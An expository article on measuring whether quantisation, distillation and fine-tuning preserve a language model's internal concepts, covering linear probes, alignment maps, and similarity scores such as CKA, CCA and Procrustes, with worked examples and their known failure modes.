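# Measuring whether fine-tuning, quantisation or distillation preserves a model's internal concepts

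## Concepts inside a model, and what it means to preserve them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word. It computes long lists of numbers as intermediate steps. Interpretability research, the study of how such networks work inside, has linked patterns in those numbers to recognisable meanings, such as "this passage is French", "this request is harmful" or "this statement is true".

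Few models stay as their developers first trained them. Engineers store them in fewer bits to fit on cheaper hardware, train smaller models to imitate them, or train them further for chat or one narrow task. These changes alter the model's internal numbers but may hardly affect its test scores. Whether the old patterns in those numbers survive is therefore a separate question, and the answer depends on what "survive" means.

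*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a language model processes a prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through several dozen layers. At every layer, it computes an internal state for each token position. This state, called the activation, is a vector of *d* numbers, where *d*, the width, is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B. Most studies take activations from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that each layer reads from and adds to. A position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model generates its answer from the last position after the final layer. A 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 3,200 activations, so a claim about where a concept lies has to name a layer and a position.

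### What a concept is

When comparing models, a concept is a property that an input has or lacks. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) represents it as an indicator that is 1 or 0 for each sample in a dataset. This definition doesn't refer to a model, so the same labelled sentences can be used for both the original and its compressed copy. Researchers disagree about how the activations encode the property.

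In the most common account, a concept is a direction in the model's activation space. For example, subtracting the mean activation over English sentences from the mean over French ones gives a vector along which activations move when the text changes from English to French. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives "English versus French" and "male versus female" as examples of what single directions encode. A linear probe uses a direction *w* to classify text. It computes the score *w·x + b*, where *x* is the activation, and labels the text French when the score is above zero.

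The vector *w* need not point in the concept direction. Suppose French adds (1, 0) to an activation and a second concept, formality, adds (1, 0.1). A probe for French alone must give zero for formality. The vector *w* = (1, −10) does this and gives 1 for French, although it is about 84 degrees from the direction that French adds. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves the general result that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost orthogonal, unless both have length near 1. A finding that "the direction moved" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which vector the researcher tracked.

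A direction also doesn't describe how a concept's examples are spread. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) points out that probe accuracy does not show whether a concept occupies a point, a round cloud or a stretched neighbourhood, and *From Stories to Features* (2026) notes that one vector may describe a concept's region only coarsely. Tang and colleagues therefore define a concept's geometry as the region its positive examples occupy. They fit a cone to this region, centred on the mean direction and cut off at the smallest and largest activation lengths. On held-out examples, these shapes contained 94% of the concept's members on average, but they also contained many non-members, so a region can accurately describe where a concept lies without distinguishing it well from its neighbours. For visual concepts, in tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, members made up only 50 to 55% of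 the examples inside the shapes, compared with 79% for concepts defined by particular words in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, learn the regions from data instead. They divide activation space into thousands of Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre *μ* and a few local axes *W*. An activation is then written as *x = μ + Wz + ε*, where *μ* is the centre of the cloud it belongs to, *Wz* is its offset along that cloud's axes, and *ε* is noise. A broad concept such as emotion covers several neighbouring clouds.

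Sparse autoencoders offer a way to define concepts without needing labels in advance. They are networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is treated as a concept, which is present when the entry is active. However, many features lack a clear meaning. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, an average of 75% of the active features were not directly interpretable from the context.

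A concept can also be defined by its set of neighbours, without reference to absolute position. The distances between the activations of every pair of inputs form a table that neuroscientists call a representational dissimilarity matrix. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this matrix as defining a system's representational geometry. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) recovers relations between concepts by comparing the weight vectors of probes trained separately for each one. Most probing studies report accuracy and discard those vectors.

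Some concepts need more than one direction in activation space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. A single direction cannot distinguish every point on a circle. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same value along the axis that passes through Monday. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles in tasks that involve counting forward through days or months. As Engels and colleagues note, the circle is still "linear" in a weak sense, because it lies in a two-dimensional plane. Other cases depart further from linearity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) shows smooth curved structures for age, temperature and colour in Llama-3.1-8B, and *The Quest for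 the Right Mediator* (2024) cites work in which non-linear probes extracted many concepts more easily than linear ones. A comparison that tests only directions can miss damage to such concepts, or report damage where a curve has only bent.

### What each modification does to the weights

Quantisation stores each weight as a small integer times a shared scale. Four bits allow sixteen integers, from −8 to 7. For the weights 0.50, −0.21 and 0.03, a scale of 0.50/7, or about 0.0714, maps the largest weight to 7. Dividing by the scale gives 7, −2.94 and 0.42, which round to 7, −3 and 0. Multiplying these integers by the scale gives 0.50, −0.214 and 0.

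The scale depends on the largest value in the group. If a fourth weight of 5.0 joined these three, the scale would rise to 0.714 and −0.21 would round to zero as well. Outliers of this kind are the main obstacle to quantising activations, which some schemes do in addition to the weights. Schemes differ in other ways. Among the quantisers that Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, compared, only GGUF rounded the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for each possible next token. GPTQ and BitsAndBytes left it alone. (Pruning, a useful comparison, sets chosen weights to zero outright.)

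Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, usually by reducing the KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's activations. The student may have fewer or narrower layers than the teacher, and its weights may not be derived from the teacher's.

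"Distillation" is also used more loosely, to mean fine-tuning an existing model on text supplied by a teacher. DeepSeek made its R1 distilled models this way, by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples curated with its large reasoning model R1, according to Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Such a student can be compared with either the teacher, which supplied the text, or the base model, which supplied the weights. Tsatsos compares it with the base model, and results of that kind don't show whether the student preserves the teacher's concepts.

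Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, so that the layer computes with *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32 (the inner dimension of *BA*), the correction has about 262,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Even with so few parameters, the correction can still change activations substantially, because its effect carries through to every later layer.

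Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning that scores a model's answers, using a program or a second model, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It can leave the model's internals almost unchanged. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the activations of reinforcement-learning checkpoints had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. This result may reflect those particular checkpoints more than reinforcement learning in general. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted at the start of reinforcement learning on a coding reward fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training.

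### Four meanings of "preserved"

The claim that a quantised model has preserved the concept "French" can mean several things. It can mean that the information is still readable, so that a refitted probe (one fitted afresh on the modified model) separates French from English. It can mean that the concept is still in the same place, so that a frozen probe (one fitted on the original model and applied unchanged) still works. It can also mean that French has kept its relations to other concepts, near Spanish and far from Korean, or that the model still uses the information when it produces its output.

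A two-dimensional example is enough to show how these differ. Suppose four sentences have the activations below, and the frozen probe labels a sentence French when the first coordinate is positive. The probe makes no mistakes on the original model. We then rotate every activation by 90 degrees.

| Sentence | Original activation | After rotation | Frozen probe's label after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
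| French A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | English, wrong |
| French B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | French, right |
| English A | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | English, right |
| English B | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | French, wrong |

The frozen probe classifies two of the four sentences correctly, which is chance. A refitted probe uses the second coordinate and classifies all four correctly. The distances have not changed, since the two French sentences are still 2 apart and French A is still 4 from English A. The concept is therefore lost according to the frozen probe, but intact according to the refitted probe and the distances.

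Stretching produces the opposite pattern. Multiplying the second coordinate of the original activations by 10 moves French A to (2, 10) and French B to (2, −10). The frozen probe still classifies all four points correctly. But French A's nearest neighbour changes from French B, now at a distance of 20, to English A, at a distance of 4. For anyone who relies on neighbourhoods, for instance to search for similar texts, the concept's relations have not been preserved.

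None of these measurements tests whether the model uses the concept. If the next layer takes its input from the first coordinate and its weights stay the same, the rotation ruins the model's output as well as the frozen probe's. If the next layer's weights rotate to match, the model's output is unchanged, even though the activations are identical to those in the first case.

Engineers apply this rotation to real models. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) multiply the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix *Q* before they quantise, so that each activation *x* becomes *xQ*, and they build the inverse rotation into the weights that read it. The normalisation step in between divides an activation by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. The rotation spreads outliers over many coordinates, so that rounding does less harm. *PrismQuant* (2026) and *ConQuR* (2026) also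 fold a rotation of the residual stream into the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that a model rotated in this way gives the same output for every input. A probe from the unrotated model reads the wrong coordinates when applied to the rotated model's raw activations, but replacing its weight vector *w* with *Qᵀw* repairs it completely, so only the later rounding can destroy information.

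Training also rotates concepts, but less neatly and by an angle that isn't known in advance. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them, without refitting, to a distilled and an instruction-tuned successor of each. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). The direction from safe to unsafe turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

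Part of the explanation is that when two classes form equal, round clouds, turning the direction between them by *θ* leaves a frozen probe with cos *θ* of their separation, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90. On the distilled models the probes kept 88 to 98%, more than the 82 to 86% that the angles predict. The probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along *w*, so a rotation among the other directions doesn't affect it. Tsatsos presents this pattern as exploratory, and four model families can hardly support a stronger claim. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, which is one reason why such an angle needs a noise floor, the score a comparison gives when nothing relevant has changed.

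Frozen probes do not always remain this accurate. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation recovered about half of the drift, and the rest required a non-orthogonal map. In the coding experiment, the frozen probe lost 0.150 and the refitted one lost 0.072. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* warns against treating the refitted probe's loss as destroyed information and the difference between the two losses as movement. This caution seems right, because a refitted linear probe can also do worse when the concept has become curved or when the same number of labels is no longer enough to find it.

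Laubrock's experiments test separately whether a concept can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses it in its answers. They compare six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, which developers made into assistants by fine-tuning on example dialogues and on preferences between answers. The models answered badly when asked whether a German text came from a human or an AI, although probes on their activations separated the two kinds well. Post-training made the answers even less sensitive to the difference, lowering *d′* by 0.34 on average. Here *d′* is computed from the answers and gives the distance between the two classes in units of their spread. Post-training had the opposite effect on answers about negated statements. Probes read the truth of these statements at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use that information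 in their answers, and post-training corrected this. Someone using only probes would have concluded that both concepts were preserved and missed the changes in the answers.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between fast suppression of behaviour and slow drift of the representation. To test whether information about a deleted rule survives fine-tuning, it fits a probe after every layer and takes the best result, so information that remains intact at any layer counts as surviving.

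A model's outputs are weak evidence about what happens inside it. Two networks can give the same answers with quite different activations, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps, a comparison Muttenthaler and colleagues use. A difference in outputs is stronger evidence. As Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, if the outputs differ, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference.

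### Setting up a comparison

Every method starts by running the same inputs through both models. Klabunde and colleagues arrange each model's activations at one layer as a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Each row must belong to the same input in both matrices, or the comparison measures a difference between texts.

For language models, this also means using the same token. Tsatsos fed prompts as raw text, without the markers that chat models expect around each turn, so base and successor received identical tokens, and averaged over the last eight. But the instruction-tuned models then run outside their normal format. Laubrock cites evidence that much of what chat fine-tuning adds is found at those markers, so leaving them out may hide the largest change. Running both formats would show how much the choice matters.

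Layers are easy to match after quantisation or fine-tuning, because layer 17 of the new model is a modified version of layer 17 of the original. A distilled student with half as many layers has no such one-to-one correspondence, so the analyst has to pair layers by relative depth or try all combinations. Trying all combinations makes it more likely that some pair will match well by chance.

A cosine also depends on the scale of each coordinate, and a few coordinates in the residual stream have very large values that can dominate it. In Tsatsos's data, the raw cosine between the two models' safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family, depending on which prompts he held out. He therefore divided each coordinate of both models' activations by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring any angles.

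### Alignment maps

The rotation example raised the question of how much movement a comparison should ignore. Let *X* be the original model's matrix and *Y* the modified model's. An alignment map is a transformation *W* that the analyst may apply to *Y* before comparing *YW* with *X*. The wider the range of transformations allowed, the fewer kinds of change the comparison can detect.

The identity map, *W = I*, compares each coordinate in one model with the same coordinate in the other, so any rotation, stretch or rescaling counts as drift. Lin and Sun argue that it suits quantised and LoRA models, because quantisation perturbs the weights in place and LoRA adapts a frozen base, so both inherit the original's coordinates. Quantisers that rotate first are an exception. The analyst should undo the known rotation *Q* before comparing, because otherwise the identity map will show very large drift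 even when the model has lost almost nothing.

An orthogonal map satisfies *WᵀW = I*. It can rotate, reflect or reorder the coordinates, but it preserves every distance and angle between activations. It can therefore undo the 90-degree rotation but not the tenfold stretch. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that comparisons of neural networks should allow this much freedom and no more. The order of neurons is arbitrary, so a comparison should ignore it. But the relative size of activations along different directions carries information, because it tends to recur across networks trained from different starting points.

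A general linear map can be any invertible matrix, so it can undo stretching and shearing as well as rotation. The argument for using one is that a following linear layer could undo the same transformation, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to such transformations. They also prove that if the width is at least the number of inputs, and each matrix has as many independent rows as there are inputs, every similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same value whatever the two models compute. This is because there are enough free coefficients for some matrix to turn *Y* into *X* exactly. XSTest has 450 prompts and the narrowest of Tsatsos's models has 3,584 coordinates, so on such data a general linear map could match the original model to an unrelated network as perfectly as to its own quantised copy.

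| Change in the modified model | Identity map | Orthogonal map | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations rotate together | visible | hidden | hidden |
| All activations grow by one factor | visible | visible, unless the score ignores overall size | hidden |
| One axis stretches more than others | visible | visible | hidden |
| Two concepts collapse onto the same points | visible | visible | visible, given enough inputs |

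None of these maps removes a constant shift of all activations, so most methods first subtract the mean activation from each matrix.

Each map corresponds to a different meaning of "preserved". The identity map corresponds to whether old tools still work, and the orthogonal map to whether relations between inputs have survived. A general linear map has the same freedom as a refitted linear probe, because if *YA = X* and *w* separates the classes in *X*, then *Aw* separates them in *Y*. No alignment map tests whether the model uses the concept. Testing that requires an intervention such as steering, which means adding a concept direction to the activations and observing the output.

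The identity map cannot be used to compare models of different widths, since a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be subtracted from one of 5,120. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) pads the narrower activations with zeros so that an orthogonal map can align them with the wider ones. The identity map is still not useful after padding, because coordinate 5 of an independently trained student has no connection with coordinate 5 of the teacher. Comparing models coordinate by coordinate is justified when they descend from the same weights, and equal width alone is not enough.

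### Who needs the answer

Preservation matters most to people who developed a monitor, probe or interpretability finding on the original model and now have to work with a modified one. Lin and Sun mention dozens of variants per base model, and each of the four base models in Tsatsos's study had at least two successors within months. An auditor who retrains a probe for every release has to collect labelled prompts, extract activations and fit the probe each time.

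What must be preserved depends on the tool. A researcher who has mapped how a model's moral concepts relate to one another needs the distances between them to stay the same, and a frozen probe that still works is little evidence of that. A developer who argues that a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises them needs evidence that the model uses this recognition when it refuses. The owner of a monitor needs the concept to stay in place. Even then, a good AUC is not quite enough, because a monitor raises an alarm at a fixed threshold. On OR-Bench, a second prompt set that was not used to train the probes, Tsatsos's frozen probes ranked prompts about as well on the distilled models as on the base models. At their default threshold, however, they flagged 38 to 68% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful, up from 29 to 42% on the base models.

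## Similarity scores for a whole layer

The simplest way to compare an original model with its modified version is to compute a single similarity score from their activations at one layer. This requires no labelled concepts, only inputs to run through both models, so a researcher can score every layer of every variant. Four such scores are in common use. They are sensitive to different changes, and some can stay close to 1 even when a concept has vanished from the layer.

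### Four scores and the changes that leave them the same

As before, *X* and *Y* hold the activations of the original and modified models, here for *n* inputs and with the means subtracted. The size of a matrix *M*, written ‖*M*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced, compares two tables of dot products. Row *i*, column *j* of the table *XXᵀ* holds the dot product of the original model's activations for inputs *i* and *j*, and *YYᵀ* is the same table for the modified model. If we treat each table as one long vector, CKA is the cosine between the two vectors. An equivalent formula is

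CKA = ‖*XᵀY*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖).

CCA looks for one direction in each activation space such that the inputs' positions along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, and each new pair of directions must give positions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The search ends when the narrower space, of width *m*, has no directions left. The average of the correlations *ρ* is the score:

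mean CCA = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ₘ) / *m*.

A variant called projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the layer's activations.

Procrustes alignment rotates one cloud of activations until it lies as close as possible to the other. If nuc(*M*) is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes), then

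Procrustes similarity = nuc(*XᵀY*) / (‖*X*‖ · ‖*Y*‖).

Some papers report a distance instead. When both matrices have size 1, the squared distance that remains after the best rotation is 2 minus twice this similarity.

For each input, neighbour overlap finds the *k* nearest other inputs in the original model and the *k* nearest in the modified model, then counts how many appear in both lists. The score is the average count divided by *k*. If the modified model's activations were unrelated to the original's, the expected score for *n* inputs would be *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.02 for 10 neighbours among 450 inputs.

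| Change to all of the modified model's activations | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Procrustes similarity | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | same | same | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same | same |
| Growth by one factor | same | same | same | same |
| Stretch along one axis | changes | same | changes | usually changes |
| Distances distorted, but their order kept | changes | usually changes | changes | same |

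The last column assumes straight-line distances. Mean CCA is as flexible as a general linear map, so it too is useless when there are no more inputs than coordinates.

### How a concept can disappear while CKA stays at 0.9999

Suppose a layer of the original model has two uncorrelated axes. One encodes sentence length and has a variance of 100. The other is +1 for French sentences and −1 for English ones, so its variance is 1. The modified model keeps the length axis exactly but replaces the French axis with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. No probe, frozen or refitted, can now separate French from English.

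With many inputs, *XᵀX*/*n* and *YᵀY*/*n* both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *XᵀY*/*n* has 100 and 0 on the diagonal, because the noise doesn't correlate with anything in the original. The scores are therefore:

- CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10000/10001, or 0.9999
- Procrustes similarity = 100 / (100 + 1) = 100/101, or 0.990
- mean CCA = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

This is because the scores weight axes differently. When two models share the same axes and variances, and *r* is the correlation between the two versions of an axis, CKA is an average of *r*² weighted by squared variance. Procrustes similarity is an average of |*r*| weighted by variance, and mean CCA weights every axis equally. An axis with a hundredth of another's variance therefore gets a ten-thousandth of its weight in CKA.

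An exact copy scores 1, but a drop to 0.9999 doesn't reliably show that a concept has been lost. CKA is also 0.9999 if the modified model leaves French untouched and only adds harmless noise, with variance 0.01, to the dominant length axis. If the modified model instead loses the length axis and keeps French, CKA falls to 0.0001, although a French probe would still work perfectly.

Mean CCA looks better here only because the example has two axes. In a layer 4,096 coordinates wide, losing one axis would leave mean CCA at 4095/4096, or 0.9998. The score would also be the same whichever axis was lost.

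Neighbour overlap depends on the number of inputs. With few inputs, an input's nearest neighbours are mostly sentences of similar length, and the two models largely agree. As more inputs are added, many have almost the same length, so which ones are nearest depends on the French axis in the original model and on noise in the modified one. At a fixed *k*, the overlap then falls towards zero. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses the general effect, which is that using a larger evaluation set with the same *k* compares the models at shorter distances. Two overlap scores are therefore hard to compare unless *k* is the same fraction of the inputs in both.

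CKA shows the same weakness on real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (directions ranked by how much variance they capture), starting with the lowest-ranked. They called a change detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. CKA passed that threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentiment as positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed its threshold at about 85% deleted, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

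PWCCA had the opposite fault. By this score, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model trained from a different initialisation than from any other layer in its own network. This fault matters mainly for a distilled student trained from scratch.

### High scores for unrelated activations

Even if no axis dominates, CKA can be misleadingly high, because its ordinary estimator is biased upward when there are many coordinates and few inputs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose with the number of columns, although the matrices were unrelated. For two random matrices with *n* rows and *d* columns each, an approximation they cite reduces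 to *d*/(*d* + *n* + 1). With 4,096 coordinates, this gives 0.90 for 450 prompts and 0.29 for 10,000.

Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions than random numbers do, which makes the bias smaller. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are the variances along a layer's principal axes, the participation ratio (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*² gives the effective number of directions. Randomly pairing the two models' inputs gives an expected CKA equal to the geometric mean of the two participation ratios divided by *n* − 1, a classical result that Shi and colleagues restate. Two layers that each have a participation ratio of 50 would score 0.11 on average with 450 randomly paired prompts.

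The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. A diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is positive in any model. With many coordinates, it is much larger than the entries around it, so the tables look alike whatever the models compute. The debiased estimator sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the remaining sums. In Murphy and colleagues' test, its estimate stayed at zero for random matrices of every width. The estimate can be slightly negative, and under random pairing its typical size is √(2/(*n*(*n* − 3))), about 0.003 for 450 inputs.

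Murphy and colleagues also compared image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same images. For brain scans (fMRI), ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the images correctly matched than after shuffling, and for magnetic recordings (MEG) it was no higher. The shuffled score also matters when comparing a model with its quantised copy. If unrelated activations score 0.90, a copy that scores 0.95 is only halfway between chance and the maximum score of 1. The shuffled score takes very little compute, and a CKA value is hard to interpret without it.

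Bias also affects the search for matching layers in a student and its teacher. An analyst may take the highest CKA over all layer pairs and correct it using the highest score from shuffled inputs. Shi and colleagues show that this correction can reverse a trend, because the chance level grows with a layer's effective number of directions. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend of CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85). Debiased CKA is safer for this search because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers.

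Papers often don't make clear which estimator they used. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) collected the CKA code from five research groups' repositories and needed 12 names to describe it. The versions differed in the kernel (the function that fills the tables, either a dot product or a curve that falls off with distance), in the estimator, and in whether they reported the cosine or the angle. They gave widely different scores on the same two datasets, and there was no simple way to convert one version's scores to another's. If one paper reports a CKA of 0.95 and another reports 0.90, the difference may come from the code.

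A high score can also accurately describe a layer's coarse layout and still mislead. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, construct a case with two distant clusters of *k* points each and swap points within one of them. CKA approaches 1 as the clusters move apart, and neighbour overlap for *k* − 1 neighbours is exactly 1, because every point keeps the same cluster-mates. If the clusters were French and English sentences, a finer concept such as formality could be scrambled throughout the French ones with little or no effect on either score.

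### Low scores for intact concepts

CKA can also fall sharply when very little has been lost. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that when some inputs move together in one direction and the rest stay put, CKA approaches a limit as the distance grows. This limit is often close to zero. For a single input of average size, it is √PR/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of inputs and PR is the participation ratio. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, moving one input far enough would reduce CKA from 1 to 0.001.

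They tested this on an image classifier. They found the boundaries that separate its ten classes in the last hidden layer, then shifted all the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of them. CKA dropped to near zero, yet the same linear classifier sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image had the same effect, but they had to be moved much further.

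Fine-tuning could plausibly have a similar effect. If safety training pushed the activations for harmful requests far from those for all other text, the concept would become easier to read and CKA would fall. Davari and colleagues note that the shifts they study may never occur in many applications, and they advise caution mainly when nobody knows how a model was produced. A quick check is to recompute the score without the few inputs whose activations changed most. If the score recovers, those inputs caused the drop, not a change across the whole layer.

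The same team showed that a network can be trained to have almost any CKA values. They trained one classifier until the grid of CKA scores between every pair of its layers resembled a goblin, a carrot or a Christmas tree, while preserving its outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% before this training and between 85.3% and 85.7% after it. So if a developer trains a student to raise its CKA with the teacher, as some low-bit distillation methods do, the same score isn't independent evidence that the concepts survived.

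Soares and colleagues propose scores that depend only on the order of distances. Their triplet index is the share of all input triplets (A, B, C) for which both models agree on whether B or C is closer to A. Their quadruplet index does the same for two separate pairs, comparing the distance between A and B with the distance between C and D. Both indices equal about 0.5 for unrelated activations, regardless of width or the number of inputs. About 18,400 random comparisons are enough to estimate either index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, even for a dataset of millions.

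In one test, Soares and colleagues moved 2% of 1,000 points by increasing distances. CKA and neighbour overlap eventually dropped to near zero, but the triplet index stayed at about 0.94 or above. It is guaranteed to stay that high because about 94% of the triplets (0.98³) contain no displaced point. The fall in neighbour overlap is surprising because that score counts local matches. They attribute it to using dot products to decide which points are near, since a very long vector can then become a neighbour of almost every point.

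These indices are still averages over a whole layer. In the two-cluster example, completely shuffling one large cluster would leave about seven eighths of the triplets in agreement, for a score of roughly 0.88. In the French example, the length axis determines most comparisons, so the triplet index would stay high even after the model lost the concept.

Whether preserving the order of distances is enough depends on how the activations are used. Shi and colleagues separate the difference between two models into a smooth distortion, which stretches or compresses distances but keeps their order, and a remaining disagreement. The distortion alone can lower CKA, in extreme cases almost to zero, but it does not affect neighbour overlap. Someone who uses activations to search for similar texts could therefore ignore a drop in CKA caused by this distortion, but it would matter to someone whose monitor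 raises an alarm at a fixed distance from a set of known harmful requests.

### Tests against known differences

Constructed cases show that a similarity score can fail, but not how often it does. To estimate how often, researchers need pairs of models whose real difference they know. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes two ways to get them. The first is to measure how much the models' predictions differ and check whether the similarity score falls as that difference grows. The second is to build groups of models that are alike within a group and different across groups, and check whether the score is higher within groups than across them.

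Ding and colleagues built an early benchmark of this kind from differences in accuracy. They took the most accurate model or layer as the reference and ranked the others twice, once by their distance from it under the similarity score and once by the difference in accuracy. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the score puts the models or layers in the same order as accuracy does.

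| What varied in the BERT models | Accuracy compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining run | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pretraining run | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Unusual sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
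| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance was the best score or close to it on each of the first three tests, so it is worth reporting beside CKA. The HANS test is the most similar to comparing several variants of one model. It used 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The copies performed almost equally on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on a difficult set ranged from zero to nearly 60%. All three scores reflected part of this difference, even though they were computed only from activations on the ordinary pairs. The scores were of little use on the antonym and numerical tests.

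These models are small and old, and none was quantised or distilled, so the ranking of the scores may not carry over. One could easily design a closer test by erasing a labelled concept from some copies of a language model, adding harmless noise to others, and checking which scores separate the two groups. Measuring whether a model's predictions are preserved is a different goal from measuring whether its concepts are. Lin and Sun's *PRISM*, for example, uses geometry to bound how much worse a variant's outputs can become.

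CKA scores also depend on the inputs used to compute them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Scores varied most from one set to another for pairs of models with middling CKA. Models with more similar activations tended to perform more alike on sets drawn from a single domain, but this correlation was consistently low on specialised sets, which include medical images. If language models behave the same way, a CKA score computed on general web text is weak evidence about a monitor used on chemistry questions.

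### What a layer's spectrum adds

All of these scores compare two models input by input, whereas a spectrum describes a single model. The spectrum lists the variances *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … along the layer's principal axes, from largest to smallest, and shows how many directions the layer effectively uses.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, summarise it with two numbers. If *p* is the share of the total variance on an axis, the effective rank, which they call RankMe, is

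RankMe = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

It equals the layer's width if all axes have the same variance, and 1 if a single axis has all the variance. The other number, *α*, describes how fast the variances shrink, assuming the *i*-th largest is proportional to *i* raised to the power −*α*. A larger *α* means that fewer axes hold most of the variance.

In the models studied, effective rank first collapsed during pretraining, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, although the training loss fell steadily. During post-training of a Llama-3.1-8B model, effective rank rose in supervised fine-tuning on example answers and rose further in training on preferences between pairs of answers. It fell in the third stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check.

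The fall coincided with a change in behaviour. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more of a set of competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that the narrower geometry goes with a narrower range of answers. They describe their evidence as mainly correlational, and the post-training result comes from one family of models.

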